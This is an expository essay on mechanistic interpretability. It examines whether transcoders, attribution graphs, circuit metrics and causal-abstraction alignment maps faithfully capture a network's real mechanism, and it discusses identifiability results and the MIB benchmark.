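Cross-layer transcoders write to multiple layers to avoid repeating features. Given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained for single layers produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them with features in the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues found this much easier to read, but in the single-layer transcoders they also saw Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then the two kinds reinforced each other. If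 the original model does this too, the cross-layer transcoder has hidden part of the model's mechanism.

### How circuit tracing builds and checks a graph

Ameisen and colleagues built a replacement model by replacing all the MLP outputs with the transcoder's reconstructions and leaving the attention layers in place. With their largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model, which had 10 million features, the replacement model's most probable next token (a word or piece of a word) matched the original's on 50% of the test tokens. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text was probably higher.

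Small errors in one layer change the inputs to the next, so the replacement model soon processes activations unlike those it was trained on. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt, record the difference between each MLP's output and its reconstruction, and add these differences back as constants. If an MLP outputs 5 and the transcoder gives 4, for instance, the local model adds 1. They also fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their recorded values.

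The local replacement model reproduces the original's activations and outputs exactly on that prompt, but this match is not evidence that the two share a mechanism. An untrained transcoder that always returned zero would match just as well, because the constant error terms would make up the whole difference. A better transcoder leaves a smaller difference, so Ameisen and colleagues also measure how much of the output depends on the error terms.

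An attribution graph is built from the local model. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs, and its arrows show how much each node directly contributes to another. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path that works out the last digit from 6 and 9, and others that estimate the size of the total. These paths combine near the end to give 95.

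The graph describes the local replacement model, so the researchers test it by intervening on the original model. They change a feature's activation, calculate how this would change the MLP outputs, and put the altered outputs into the original model. When they suppressed the features for a final 6, the model answered 98, which keeps the tens digit of 95 and ends in 8, the last digit of 9 + 9. When they suppressed the features for a final 9, it answered 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92. The first result fits the graph closely, but the second suggests that some of the fit is luck.

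In another experiment, Anthropic's researchers replaced a feature for Texas with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that this kind of check is partly independent of the transcoder, because the answer comes from the original model. If the transcoder had misrepresented the computation, the effects it predicted would tend not to appear.

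Intervention experiments are only a partly independent test of the graph. Suppose a graph shows feature A activating B, B activating C, and C making a word more likely. According to Ameisen and colleagues, an intervention on A is nearly certain to change B, because the method defines both features by fixed directions and holds attention constant. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether C and the word's probability change as predicted.

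In tests of these predictions on the 18-layer model, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72, across 20 prompts, with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. When the same changes were made to the local replacement and the original, the directions of the two effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. The discrepancies then grew from layer to layer, especially in the size of the effects, and the sizes diverged more with larger transcoders.

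The successful case studies were also easier tests than these measurements. The researchers usually changed several related features together and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. They often had to push features to negative values, because setting them to zero barely changed the output. They conclude that the graphs may be accurate at a very coarse level.

The interventions also can't reveal errors about attention, since both models keep the attention patterns fixed. When "Aunt" appears again in a text that has already mentioned "Aunt Sally", the graph for Haiku traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came just before it.

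### A transcoder that memorises what its target does not

Olah trained transcoders on a target with a known mechanism. The target takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each. A faithful transcoder has two features for each number x, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and the transcoders learned almost exactly these when trained on ordinary random data.

He then repeated one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), in the training data. The target treats p like any other list, but the transcoder learned a feature that responded specifically to p and returned all of it. This happened even when p made up only 5% of the data. The features for the first three numbers also shifted so that they stayed inactive on p.

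The transcoder memorises p because training penalises active features. A faithful transcoder needs three active features to process p, while one with the special feature needs only one. The more often p occurs, the more memorising it reduces the total penalty. Olah found that the amount of memorisation depended on how often p occurred multiplied by how strongly training penalised activity. If either is zero, memorising p doesn't reduce the penalty.

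The special feature gives the right output on p for the wrong reason, and a small change to the input can expose this. As a simple version of it, take

p · ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

On p, the ReLU gives 1 and the output is p, which is correct. If x₁ rises to 1.1, the target returns (1.1, 1, 1, 0, …), but the special feature returns (1.1, 1.1, 1.1, 0, …), because an increase in any of the three numbers raises all three outputs.

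The Jacobian records these responses in a table, which gives the rate at which each output changes with each input. For the first three numbers at p, the two tables are

| | Target: x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Special feature: x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First output | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second output | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Third output | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Olah added a penalty for the squared difference between the target's Jacobian and the transcoder's. Computing whole Jacobians for a large model would take a lot of computation, so he compared how the two layers respond to a small change in a random direction, which gives the same penalty on average. The special feature disappeared, but the features for the first three numbers remained slightly distorted.

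For a single ReLU layer, the Jacobian is a sum of contributions from the active neurons, each determined by that neuron's input and output weights. Matching the Jacobian therefore constrains the mechanism more than matching the output does. The penalty can also be seen as testing the transcoder on inputs immediately around each training example, where memorising the example is not enough.

The transcoder might still match the Jacobian without using the target's mechanism. It could learn features with large weights that are only barely active, which would change the Jacobian while adding little to the sparsity penalty. Olah thinks a penalty closer to a count of active features helps to prevent this.

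A perfect match may also be undesirable. Networks seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons, so the neurons that represent one concept also help to represent others. When only one of these concepts is present, the Jacobian also contains weak responses related to the others, and a readable proxy should probably leave them out. Olah presents this work as preliminary and asks readers to have low confidence in it. The experiment shows that sparsity can produce a false mechanism, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in transcoders for language models.

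### A lookup table in place of two steps

Olah notes that an ordinary transcoder is limited in how far it can diverge from its target, because it has to match the network after each layer and so has only one nonlinear step in which to do something different. A cross-layer transcoder has more freedom, because features that read from an early layer can directly supply the outputs of later layers.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests what this freedom does on the hand-built XOR network. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32 features per layer on all 16 inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reconstructed both layers perfectly using eight features in the first layer and none in the second. Four of these features detected the four inputs for which the answer is true, and the other four detected cases in which a pair of input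 values agreed.

The transcoder had replaced the network's two-step computation with a lookup table. Transcoders trained separately for each layer also reconstructed everything perfectly, but their second-layer features read only from e, f, g and h, as the original neuron does. Both proxies fit the network perfectly, but its weights show that only the per-layer transcoders preserved the two-step computation.

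The researchers trace the error to the sparsity penalty, which rises little when an already active feature writes to another layer. Suppose a feature writes to 16 layers with output weights of length 1 for each. The vector that joins these weights has length √16 = 4, whereas 16 separate features would have a total length of 16. The tanh function lowers the penalty further, since a single active feature can never add more than λ, no matter how many layers it writes to. Training can therefore use fewer features by moving later computation into early layers.

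The toy network is weaker evidence for this incentive than for the error. On the four inputs with a true answer, three of the original's five neurons are active, while the lookup table uses one feature. On the other twelve, the original has at most one active neuron, and the table has two or three active features. Over all 16 inputs, the original averages 1.25 active neurons and the table about two active features. These counts aren't conclusive, because the penalty also depends on the sizes of weights and activations. But they suggest that copying the original's neurons might have been the sparser solution, and that training produced the shortcut for other reasons.

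Matching Jacobians could prevent the shortcut, depending on which Jacobian one matches. Near an input with a true answer, such as (+1, −1, −1, +1), the original and the corresponding neuron in a four-neuron lookup table both compute a − b − c + d − 3, so they respond identically to small changes. On the other 12 inputs, both Jacobians are zero under the usual software convention that ReLU has a slope of 0 at 0. Matching how the final output depends on a, b, c and d at the 16 inputs would therefore not rule out this table. Matching how the second layer's output depends on that layer's input would expose the shortcut, because the original responds to e, f, g and h, and a transcoder with no active second-layer features does not.

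The evidence from language models is indirect, since nobody knows their true circuits. The researchers trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer. The cross-layer version often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. The version with separate transcoders, which they also trained jointly across layers, had similar numbers in every layer. We would expect this difference if cross-layer training moved computation into earlier layers.

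They also compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google. In the graphs from a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all the contribution to the top output came from features in the first two layers. In the graphs from single-layer transcoders, the contributions built up roughly evenly with depth. Other groups had trained these two sets of transcoders, so differences in training may account for part of the contrast. A good cross-layer transcoder would also show a concentration in early layers if later layers merely repeated early features.

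Their most informative example is the MIT licence, a standard software licence that Gemma has memorised. After the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". In the single-layer transcoders, one group of features promotes forms of "sell", and another promotes present-tense verbs in general. The cross-layer graph has no counterpart to the second group and suggests that the model simply looks up the memorised text.

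The general verb features were active on 11 of 20 other prompts with lists of present-tense verbs, and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them made the model continue the licence with "selling", and suppressing them on an invented licence had a similar effect. This favours the account in which general grammar contributes to the memorised answer. But steering can change an answer through a direction that the model doesn't normally use, and the researchers accept that the cross-layer account may be correct here.

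They propose penalising the output weights for each layer separately, so that writing to 16 layers would incur about the same penalty as using 16 features. They had not tested this when they published the results online. A commenter who tried something similar on another model, Qwen 3, saw little change in how active features were spread across layers. This is one informal result, but it is a reason to doubt that the shape of the penalty is the whole explanation.

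### How the choice of measurement changes the score

Researchers who agree to judge a proxy by its outputs must still decide how to compare those outputs with the target's. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) showed how much this choice matters for circuits, which researchers test by ablating everything outside them.

Their main case was a circuit in GPT-2 for sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the next word should be "Mary". The score is the circuit's preference for the right name over the wrong one, as a percentage of the full model's preference. The circuit's discoverers had reported 87%. Miller and colleagues varied the method in ways that seem minor and obtained scores from below 0% to above 100%:

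- Ablating individual connections instead of whole components raised the score substantially.
- Replacing activations with their values on another sentence, instead of an average over many sentences, tended to lower it.
- Ablating components at every position in the sentence, instead of only those the circuit leaves out, also lowered it.

The score also depends on whether the preferences are averaged before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's preferences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 3. Averaging the preferences first gives 2.5 for both the model and the circuit, so the score is 100%. Calculating the percentages first gives 50% and 300%, which average to 175%. The circuit doesn't reproduce the model's preference on either sentence, but a reader couldn't tell that from either score. Miller and colleagues found that scores varied widely across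 individual prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent.

Miller and colleagues argue that part of the disagreement is about what the circuit is supposed to explain. One of their targets was a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that calculates what proportion of the preceding characters are x. One of its connections carries positional information that is the same for every input. If ablation sets the connection to zero, this information is lost, so the circuit must include the connection. If ablation instead substitutes the connection's value on another input, the information is preserved, so the circuit can omit the connection. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to miss part of the correct circuit, but all three recovered it perfectly once Miller and colleagues compared their results with the correct circuit for the kind of ablation each method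 used.

A replacement model lets researchers run a complete substitute without ablating everything outside a circuit, but its scores still depend on how they measure fit. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes reconstruction, how well a transcoder matches an MLP's output, from replacement, how well the altered model as a whole matches the original. The transcoders it tested reconstructed the MLP's output about as well as some proxies made from the network's own neurons, but they changed the whole model's predictions considerably more.

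A high rate of agreement should also be compared with a baseline. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses transcoders to capture how a reasoning model differs from its base model. With the transcoders added, the base model's most probable token matched the reasoning model's 86% to 91% of the time. Without them, it already matched 61% of the time, because many tokens are easy to predict.

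The same study found that the match between internal activations can also be misleading. When the researchers removed one term from the training loss, the error in the activations stayed low, but swapping only some of the reasoning model's layers for the adapted ones made the outputs much less accurate. An average error over activations weights all differences equally, whether or not later layers use them. A test that runs the remaining layers can separate the differences that are used from those that aren't.

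Recent papers nevertheless draw conclusions about circuits from similar outputs. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs of an image generator with transcoders and ran it on 512 prompts. Because the images were qualitatively the same, it concluded that the transcoders were faithful enough for circuit analysis. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) failed to find one kind of circuit in a small language model. The replacement model agreed with the original on 98.7% of tokens, so the paper concluded that a poor transcoder was not the reason. The lookup table is a counterexample to that inference, because it agreed with the XOR network on every input but had no second step to find.

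A close fit is some evidence that the proxy uses the target's mechanism, but it isn't proof. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares a transcoder with a sparse autoencoder on a network whose true features are known. The transcoder fit better, with a normalised error of 0.01 compared with 0.038, and it also recovered the features better. The directions in which its features wrote had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, compared with 0.465 for the autoencoder. But a similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45°, so even with an error of only 1%, the transcoder had features that pointed well away from the true ones.

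### Whether new inputs can settle the question

Unfamiliar inputs may reveal that a proxy uses a different mechanism from its target. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this by training transformers on tasks such as completing code and processing balanced brackets, then simplifying each model's internal representations, for instance by reducing the number of dimensions or grouping similar activations. The simplified proxies matched the originals more closely on familiar kinds of data than on tests that required systematic generalisation.

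Some original models generalised to the new cases while their proxies failed, so anyone relying on the proxy would have underestimated the model. In other cases, the proxy generalised better than the original. This second kind of error is more worrying for safety, because a researcher could find a tidy rule in the proxy and wrongly expect the model to follow it.

These proxies compress a network's existing representations, whereas transcoders learn new features, so the results may not carry over. But Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk with transcoders. Even one with no error on its training data could have learned a different function and fail on other inputs. They hope that broad training data and the requirement to match every layer will reduce the risk, but they can't guarantee it. In one of their examples, a user disguised a request for malware by garbling its spelling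 and capitals. Nearly all the graph's nodes for the garbled text were error terms, so nobody could trace why the model refused. The error terms made this failure visible, but they wouldn't reveal a transcoder that fits a prompt closely by a different mechanism.

Someone who commented on the cross-layer study argued that a false mechanism matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. The commenter asked the researchers to show that their transcoder failed on inputs other than +1 and −1. A four-neuron lookup table does fail on some of these inputs, such as a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and c = d = 1.

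Georg Lange, who proposed the study's research question, agreed that such a test would be useful but said that faithfulness is a stronger requirement. Two models could both multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Like selection sort and insertion sort, they would give the same output on any new input.

Lange is right about what "mechanism" means. The answer to the commenter's challenge is that mistakes about the mechanism matter because they can affect predictions about what happens when a model is changed. If someone removes the component that adds, the first multiplier fails in a different way from the second. In the licence example, someone who wants to stop Gemma from reciting the text needs to know whether removing a memorised lookup would be enough, or whether general grammar would still help to produce the next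 word. A proxy's fit to past outputs can't show which is true. The direct test is to remove the supposed lookup from Gemma itself and see what it writes.

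## Can the evidence single out one explanation?

Removing a component from a network can refute one explanation of how the network works and still leave several others that predict the same result. An explanation is identifiable if no other explanation fits the evidence equally well. Researchers seldom claim this explicitly, but many assume it when they write about "the circuit" for a task. Two results from 2025 give reasons to doubt that explanations are identifiable. In one, researchers listed every explanation they could find that passed the usual tests in very small networks. The other is a theorem about what happens when the alignment map can be arbitrarily complex.

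### Counting the explanations of a small network

The networks in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* compute simple Boolean functions. The main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes the XOR of two input bits. Explaining it means identifying which logic gates, such as AND and OR, it combines to get XOR, and which neurons compute them.

The researchers first looked for circuits and then interpreted them. They ran every possible subnetwork with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 still computed XOR perfectly. They then labelled the neurons in each of these circuits with logic gates, working from the inputs towards the output. A label was valid if some cutoff on the neuron's activation separated the cases where the gate returns 1 from those where it returns 0. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid sets of labels, or 45,543 in total.

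They also tried starting from an algorithm. They chose two formulas for XOR and searched the network for neurons that could hold each formula's intermediate values, accepting only placements with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. Both formulas had acceptable placements, 159 in total.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks where the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. The circuit figures are probably too low, because the researchers tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

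Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. A network with less spare capacity seems to allow fewer explanations. This gives some hope for language models, which have to fit many tasks into the same neurons, but nobody has shown that the same effect occurs in them. The result was less encouraging for a larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, which had two layers of 128 neurons followed by three layers of three. The last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits. Each of these can be joined to all the earlier layers to make a valid circuit for the full network, so the full network has at least 3,209 as well.

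### How much the rival explanations disagree

The counts don't measure how different the explanations are. For one circuit in another XOR network, the paper's appendix lists all 24 valid sets of labels, so they can be compared. In half of them, one first-layer neuron computes NAND ("not both") and its neighbour computes NOR ("neither"). In the other half, the two neurons swap roles.

The listed cutoffs suggest a simple reason for this apparent contradiction. Each neuron's activation seems to fall as more of the inputs are true, so it has three levels. A two-valued label needs a cutoff between two of those levels.

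| Inputs that are true | Activation | Value with a low cutoff | Value with a high cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | highest | 1 | 1 |
| One | middle | 1 | 0 |
| Both | lowest | 0 | 0 |
| Resulting label | | NAND | NOR |

A three-valued variable that counts how many inputs are true would describe both neurons without forcing a choice. The disagreement comes from allowing only logic gates.

Other sets of labels differ only in cases that never arise from the network's inputs. In one set, the output neuron negates the first of the two neurons it reads from. In another, it returns 1 only when the first is 0 and the second is 1. These gates give different results only when both neurons are 0, and none of the four possible inputs produces that combination. A researcher could produce it by intervening, but the search for labels did not include interventions.

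Some of the algorithms are also closely related. Two of the formulas that passed in this network are "not both, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)". They fit the same neurons, but where one labels a neuron "not both", the other labels it "both", with 1 and 0 swapped. The researchers say they excluded trivial variants of this kind from their larger experiments, so relabelling can't be the only reason that multiple explanations fit.

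Some disagreements between explanations are real. Under one set of labels, the output neuron negates the first neuron it reads from and ignores the second, while under another it copies the second and ignores the first. Someone who wanted to disable the network's XOR by removing a single neuron would need to know which is right. The circuit and its labels fit the data in both cases, but removing each neuron in turn could show which is right.

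### A theorem about flexible alignment maps

Interventions settle such questions only if researchers agree on what counts as intervening on a given variable. In causal abstraction, the alignment map determines this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function of a layer's activations. They proved that an algorithm then counts as an abstraction of a network whenever five conditions hold:

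- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as all finite texts can.
- No two inputs put any layer in the same state. Sutter and colleagues prove that this is almost certain for a transformer with random weights, if one ignores rounding.
- At every layer, for each possible output, some setting of the activations makes the network return it.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron and still leave one spare in every layer.
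- The network gives the correct answer on every input.

The last condition means that the network and the algorithm have the same outputs, so the theorem is narrower than the abstract's claim that any network can be mapped to any algorithm. But algorithms with the same outputs can differ in every intermediate step, and the theorem still implies that IIA cannot distinguish between them.

A small example shows how the map does this. Suppose a network computes x₁ AND x₂ and has the answer by its last hidden layer. Slight traces of x₁ and x₂ remain in that layer, so each of the four input combinations leaves it in a different state. The proxy wrongly represents the layer as holding a variable V, equal to x₁, that the network has yet to combine with x₂.

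The map translates each state into a pair of codes, both of which identify the input. For example, the state for the input 10 becomes (10, 10). The first code represents V and the second represents everything else. Combining the first code from the source 10 with the second from the base 01 gives (10, 01). According to the algorithm, V is then 1 and x₂ is 1, so the output should be 1. No input produces this pair, so the map's designer can translate it back into any unused state of the layer, and will choose one from which the network outputs 1.

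The table gives the output the algorithm requires for each pair. The four bold entries come from ordinary runs, in which the source and base are the same.

| | Base 00 | Base 01 | Base 10 | Base 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source 00 | **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Source 01 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 |
| Source 10 | 0 | 1 | **0** | 1 |
| Source 11 | 0 | 1 | 0 | **1** |

The designer makes 12 separate choices, one for each of the other entries, and the IIA is 100%. The network never combines V with x₂ after this layer, but the map contains a lookup table of the results of combining them.

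The general proof repeats these two steps at every layer that holds a variable. First, it gives each state a code in which every coordinate identifies the whole state, so any single coordinate determines every variable. Then it assigns each mixture of codes to an unused state that leads to the right output. There are always enough unused states, because inputs and interventions can produce only countably many states, while real-valued activations have uncountably many possible settings.

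This argument depends on limiting interventions to values that the network produces on some input, perhaps after an earlier intervention. Researchers mostly use interventions of this kind, but Beckers and Halpern's definition also covers values that no input produces, so the theorem doesn't show that their stricter definition is trivial.

### What flexible maps do in practice

A map can exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps. They compared groups of single neurons, the kind of rotation distributed alignment search learns, and reversible neural networks of various sizes.

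The first task was to judge whether two pairs of objects stand in the same relation. When the map was a rotation, the hypothesis that the network makes two separate equality judgements fit early layers well and the third layer poorly, which is a familiar result. When the map was a reversible network, the hypothesis fit almost perfectly at every layer, so the scores no longer showed where the judgements happen. On a network with random weights, the most flexible maps reached an IIA of over 80%, compared with about 50% by chance.

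Even these maps did not fit one false hypothesis well, the algorithm that stores the identity of the first object. It stayed at around 50%, although the theorem suggests that a perfect map should exist. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on only 1,000 interventions instead of 1.28 million, it fitted more than 99% of them. They conclude that the map was probably too small to memorise the larger set. A map of limited size therefore cannot fit everything, even if it is non-linear.

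The experiments on language models used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. The algorithm outputs B if the order is ABAB and A if it is ABBA.

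With a flexible map, this algorithm fitted randomly initialised models of every size perfectly. It also fitted the two smallest trained models, though less well, and neither can do the task. This can happen because IIA counts only runs with an intervention. When source and base differ, the intervention puts the network into a new state, and the map can be fitted so that this state leads to the right answer even if the network gets both original sentences wrong. Checking the network's ordinary accuracy first would catch these cases, but it would not catch a network that does the task with a different algorithm.

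Sutter and colleagues also followed the largest model through training, where it began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. An eight-layer reversible network fitted the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers did so only later, and rotations came close only at the end, their scores rising roughly in line with the model's accuracy. Of five copies of this model trained from different starting points, one learned the task but yielded no good alignment, which Sutter and colleagues attribute mainly to poor training of the map.

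### The argument that any system runs any program

Philosophers had a similar dispute about what it takes for a physical object to run a program. Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary object runs every program that moves through a finite set of states without taking input. A rock, for example, is never in exactly the same physical state twice. To show that it runs a program that alternates between states A and B, we can therefore define A as "the rock's state in the first or third minute" and B as "its state in the second or fourth". The rock then goes through A, B, A, B. John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him had some pattern of molecular movements that matched the structure of a word-processing program.

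David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a program also specifies what would have happened if the system had been in another state or received another input. Putnam's labels cover only what the rock actually did. Chalmers also required that a program's separate variables correspond to separate parts of the object, each of which could vary independently of the others.

Causal abstraction includes much the same answer. Interventions test what would have happened if part of the system had been different, and Beckers and Halpern's constructive abstraction gives each high-level variable its own cluster of low-level variables. A rock labelled in Putnam's way fails this test because his labels don't specify the result of changing one part.

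The theorem shows that this answer is incomplete if the map is unrestricted. Its condition that no two inputs produce the same state serves the same purpose as Putnam's assumption that the rock never repeats a state. In both arguments, distinct states can be given any labels. Sutter and colleagues also label the states that interventions produce, which is why their map passes tests that Putnam's labels would fail. Their result doesn't apply to rocks, since it needs a system that already gives the right outputs. But to rule out false explanations of a network, a defender of causal abstraction has to restrict how the parts may be labelled.

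### Restricting the map or charging for its complexity

The most common restriction is to allow only rotations, which assumes that networks store variables along directions in their activations. One reason to believe this is that each layer begins by taking weighted sums, so anything stored along a direction is immediately available to the next layer. Sutter and colleagues object that networks compute non-linear functions, so there is no prior reason to expect them to store everything linearly. Other researchers have found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. But a rotation can isolate the plane that contains a circle, which weakens this evidence against the assumption. The onion-like representations in recurrent networks are harder to reconcile with it.

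A researcher who assumes linear storage can't use the result to test that assumption. Sutter and colleagues find it suggestive that rotations tracked the language model's accuracy while flexible maps did not, but say they can't turn this intuition into an argument. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that even they can learn part of the task.

One could penalize complicated maps rather than forbid them. This assumes that true alignments tend to be simpler than invented ones. The AND example gives this assumption some support. Unlike a true alignment, an invented map needs a table with a separate entry for every mixture of two different inputs, which means 12 entries for four inputs and 9,900 for a hundred.

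However, researchers still have to decide how much extra accuracy justifies how much extra complexity. If a one-layer map scores 90% and an eight-layer map scores 100%, they can't tell from the scores alone which to believe. Researchers had the same problem with probes. They tried controlling for a probe's ability to memorise, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, and measuring its description length in bits. According to Sutter and colleagues, none of these methods solved the problem. They advise researchers to use linear maps where they have reason to expect information to be stored linearly, and otherwise to examine the trade-off case by case.

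Neither remedy works for the small XOR networks. The maps there were already about as simple as possible, using a cutoff on each neuron's activation, yet many explanations still passed. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't help much either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* reports that simplicity could not single out one explanation in its experiments, and asks whether one extra node is a good enough reason to dismiss an entirely different account. The richer interventions that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends seem more promising for these networks.

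### Testing the map on new inputs

The theorem's map uses complete knowledge of every input, which Sutter and colleagues describe as an extreme form of overfitting. The proof gives no reason to expect that a map learned from some inputs will work on others. One can therefore require a map to work on inputs it was not learned from, because a claim about a mechanism is partly a claim about untested cases.

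The result depends on how the test inputs differ from the training inputs. In the main experiments on Pythia, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences, and the flexible maps still fitted randomly initialised models perfectly. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, they could no longer find an alignment for the randomly initialised 410-million-parameter model. For the trained version, the flexible map still fitted perfectly and the rotation scored reasonably well.

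This is the most encouraging result in the paper because the test didn't assume linear storage, yet it separated a model that had learned the task from one that hadn't. But the result covers a single task, model and layer. The researcher also has to know which differences matter. Someone who hadn't thought of changing the names would have concluded that the random model used the algorithm.

A map can also generalise because it has learned the computation itself, like the map that computes XOR from mere copies of a and b. Testing on new inputs reveals a map that has memorised its answers, but not whether the network or the map performs the computation. It also can't distinguish between two algorithms that both generalise, and if a network's only inputs are two bits, there are no substantially new inputs to test.

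### Accepting more than one explanation

The remaining replies don't require a single explanation. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that evidence identifies a class of explanations that can't be told apart with the available experiments. For example, if changing a layer's activations makes a language model refuse a request, a researcher may conclude that the change affects refusals under the conditions tested, but not that she has found the refusal mechanism.

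On this view, researchers should report what all the explanations in the class have in common. In all 24 sets of labels for the XOR circuit, one first-layer neuron computes NAND and the other NOR, but which neuron computes which varies. A more useful common description is that both neurons respond to the number of true inputs, but researchers can find it only by looking beyond the labels. So this reply assumes that researchers can survey the class and find a good way to describe it. They could do that for 24 candidates, but a large network may have too many to list.

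Extra assumptions can make the class smaller. Joshi and colleagues recommend causal representation learning, a field that studies when hidden causes can be recovered from data. Their example is sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of samples that differ in an unknown number of concepts. Under its assumptions, the method provably recovers the concepts that vary, except for their order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, it can't separate them. Whether such a method is justified therefore depends on facts about the data, which researchers can at least examine, whereas the claim that networks store variables linearly is about the network they are trying to understand.

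Finally, one could argue that different explanations answer different questions. This is plausible when one account describes a network's overall strategy and another describes its individual neurons. It doesn't explain the XOR results, because the researchers held the question and the standard of success fixed. A pragmatist may still say that the choice between two explanations doesn't matter if both are equally useful for predicting and controlling the network. Physicists accept something like this with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different entities but make the same predictions.

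That reply works only if the explanations have the same implications for everything the user might want to do. It would work for the two XOR formulas that differ only in which value is called 1, but not for the two accounts of the output neuron, because they differ on which neuron one could remove without affecting the answer.

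## Do the formalisms help interpretability research?

Someone who has to decide which neuron to remove wants a theory of explanation that helps her decide. A definition can be mathematically sound and give no such help, so it makes sense to judge the formal accounts by what they do for research. A useful account should do most of the following:

- reject some explanations that looked right, since a standard that approves whatever researchers already believe adds nothing
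- yield a method or benchmark that other people can use
- make rival explanations comparable, so that measurements can settle disagreements between their supporters
- predict what a network does on inputs that played no part in finding the explanation
- apply to large models, which are the ones people most need to understand

### What a benchmark built on interventions found

The most systematic evidence concerns causal abstraction. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) because researchers had been testing each new method in their own way. Its users work with the same tasks, models and pairs of inputs, and submit results for scoring on a hidden test set. The models range from GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) to Llama 3.1 (8 billion).

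Half of the benchmark tests methods for finding a hypothesised algorithm's variables inside a network. For example, a model might add 17 and 25 by carrying the one, whereas 30 + 47 needs no carry. If a researcher has found the directions that store the carry, replacing their values in the first sum with those from the second should change the model's answer from 42 to 32. The score is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) over many such pairs. Mueller and colleagues exclude questions that the model gets wrong without intervention, which guards against fitting an algorithm to a model that can't do the task.

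The pairs can also distinguish closely related variables. For multiple-choice questions, the hypothesised algorithm finds the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter at that position. Suppose the right answer is the fourth of options A, B, C and D in the base question, and the second of P, Q, R and S in the source question. Replacing the position should make the model answer B, but replacing the letter should make it answer Q.

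Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the directions it replaces. A simpler procedure learns which of a layer's neurons to replace, and Mueller and colleagues also applied it to the features of sparse autoencoders. As a baseline, they replaced all of a layer's activations at one position in the text. The table gives IIA averaged over layers, in percent, for three of the variables. To score well on a city's country, an intervention must change the model's answers about the country but not about the continent or language.

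| Variable | Model | DAS | Selected neurons | Selected autoencoder features | All activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer | Gemma 2 2B | 77 | 63 | 51 | 44 |
| Position of the right answer | Llama 3.1 8B | 77 | 66 | 58 | 46 |
| Country of a city | Gemma 2 2B | 57 | 53 | 49 | 49 |
| Country of a city | Llama 3.1 8B | 58 | 53 | 50 | 47 |
| Carry in addition | Gemma 2 2B | 31 | 33 | 32 | 29 |
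| Carry in addition | Llama 3.1 8B | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |

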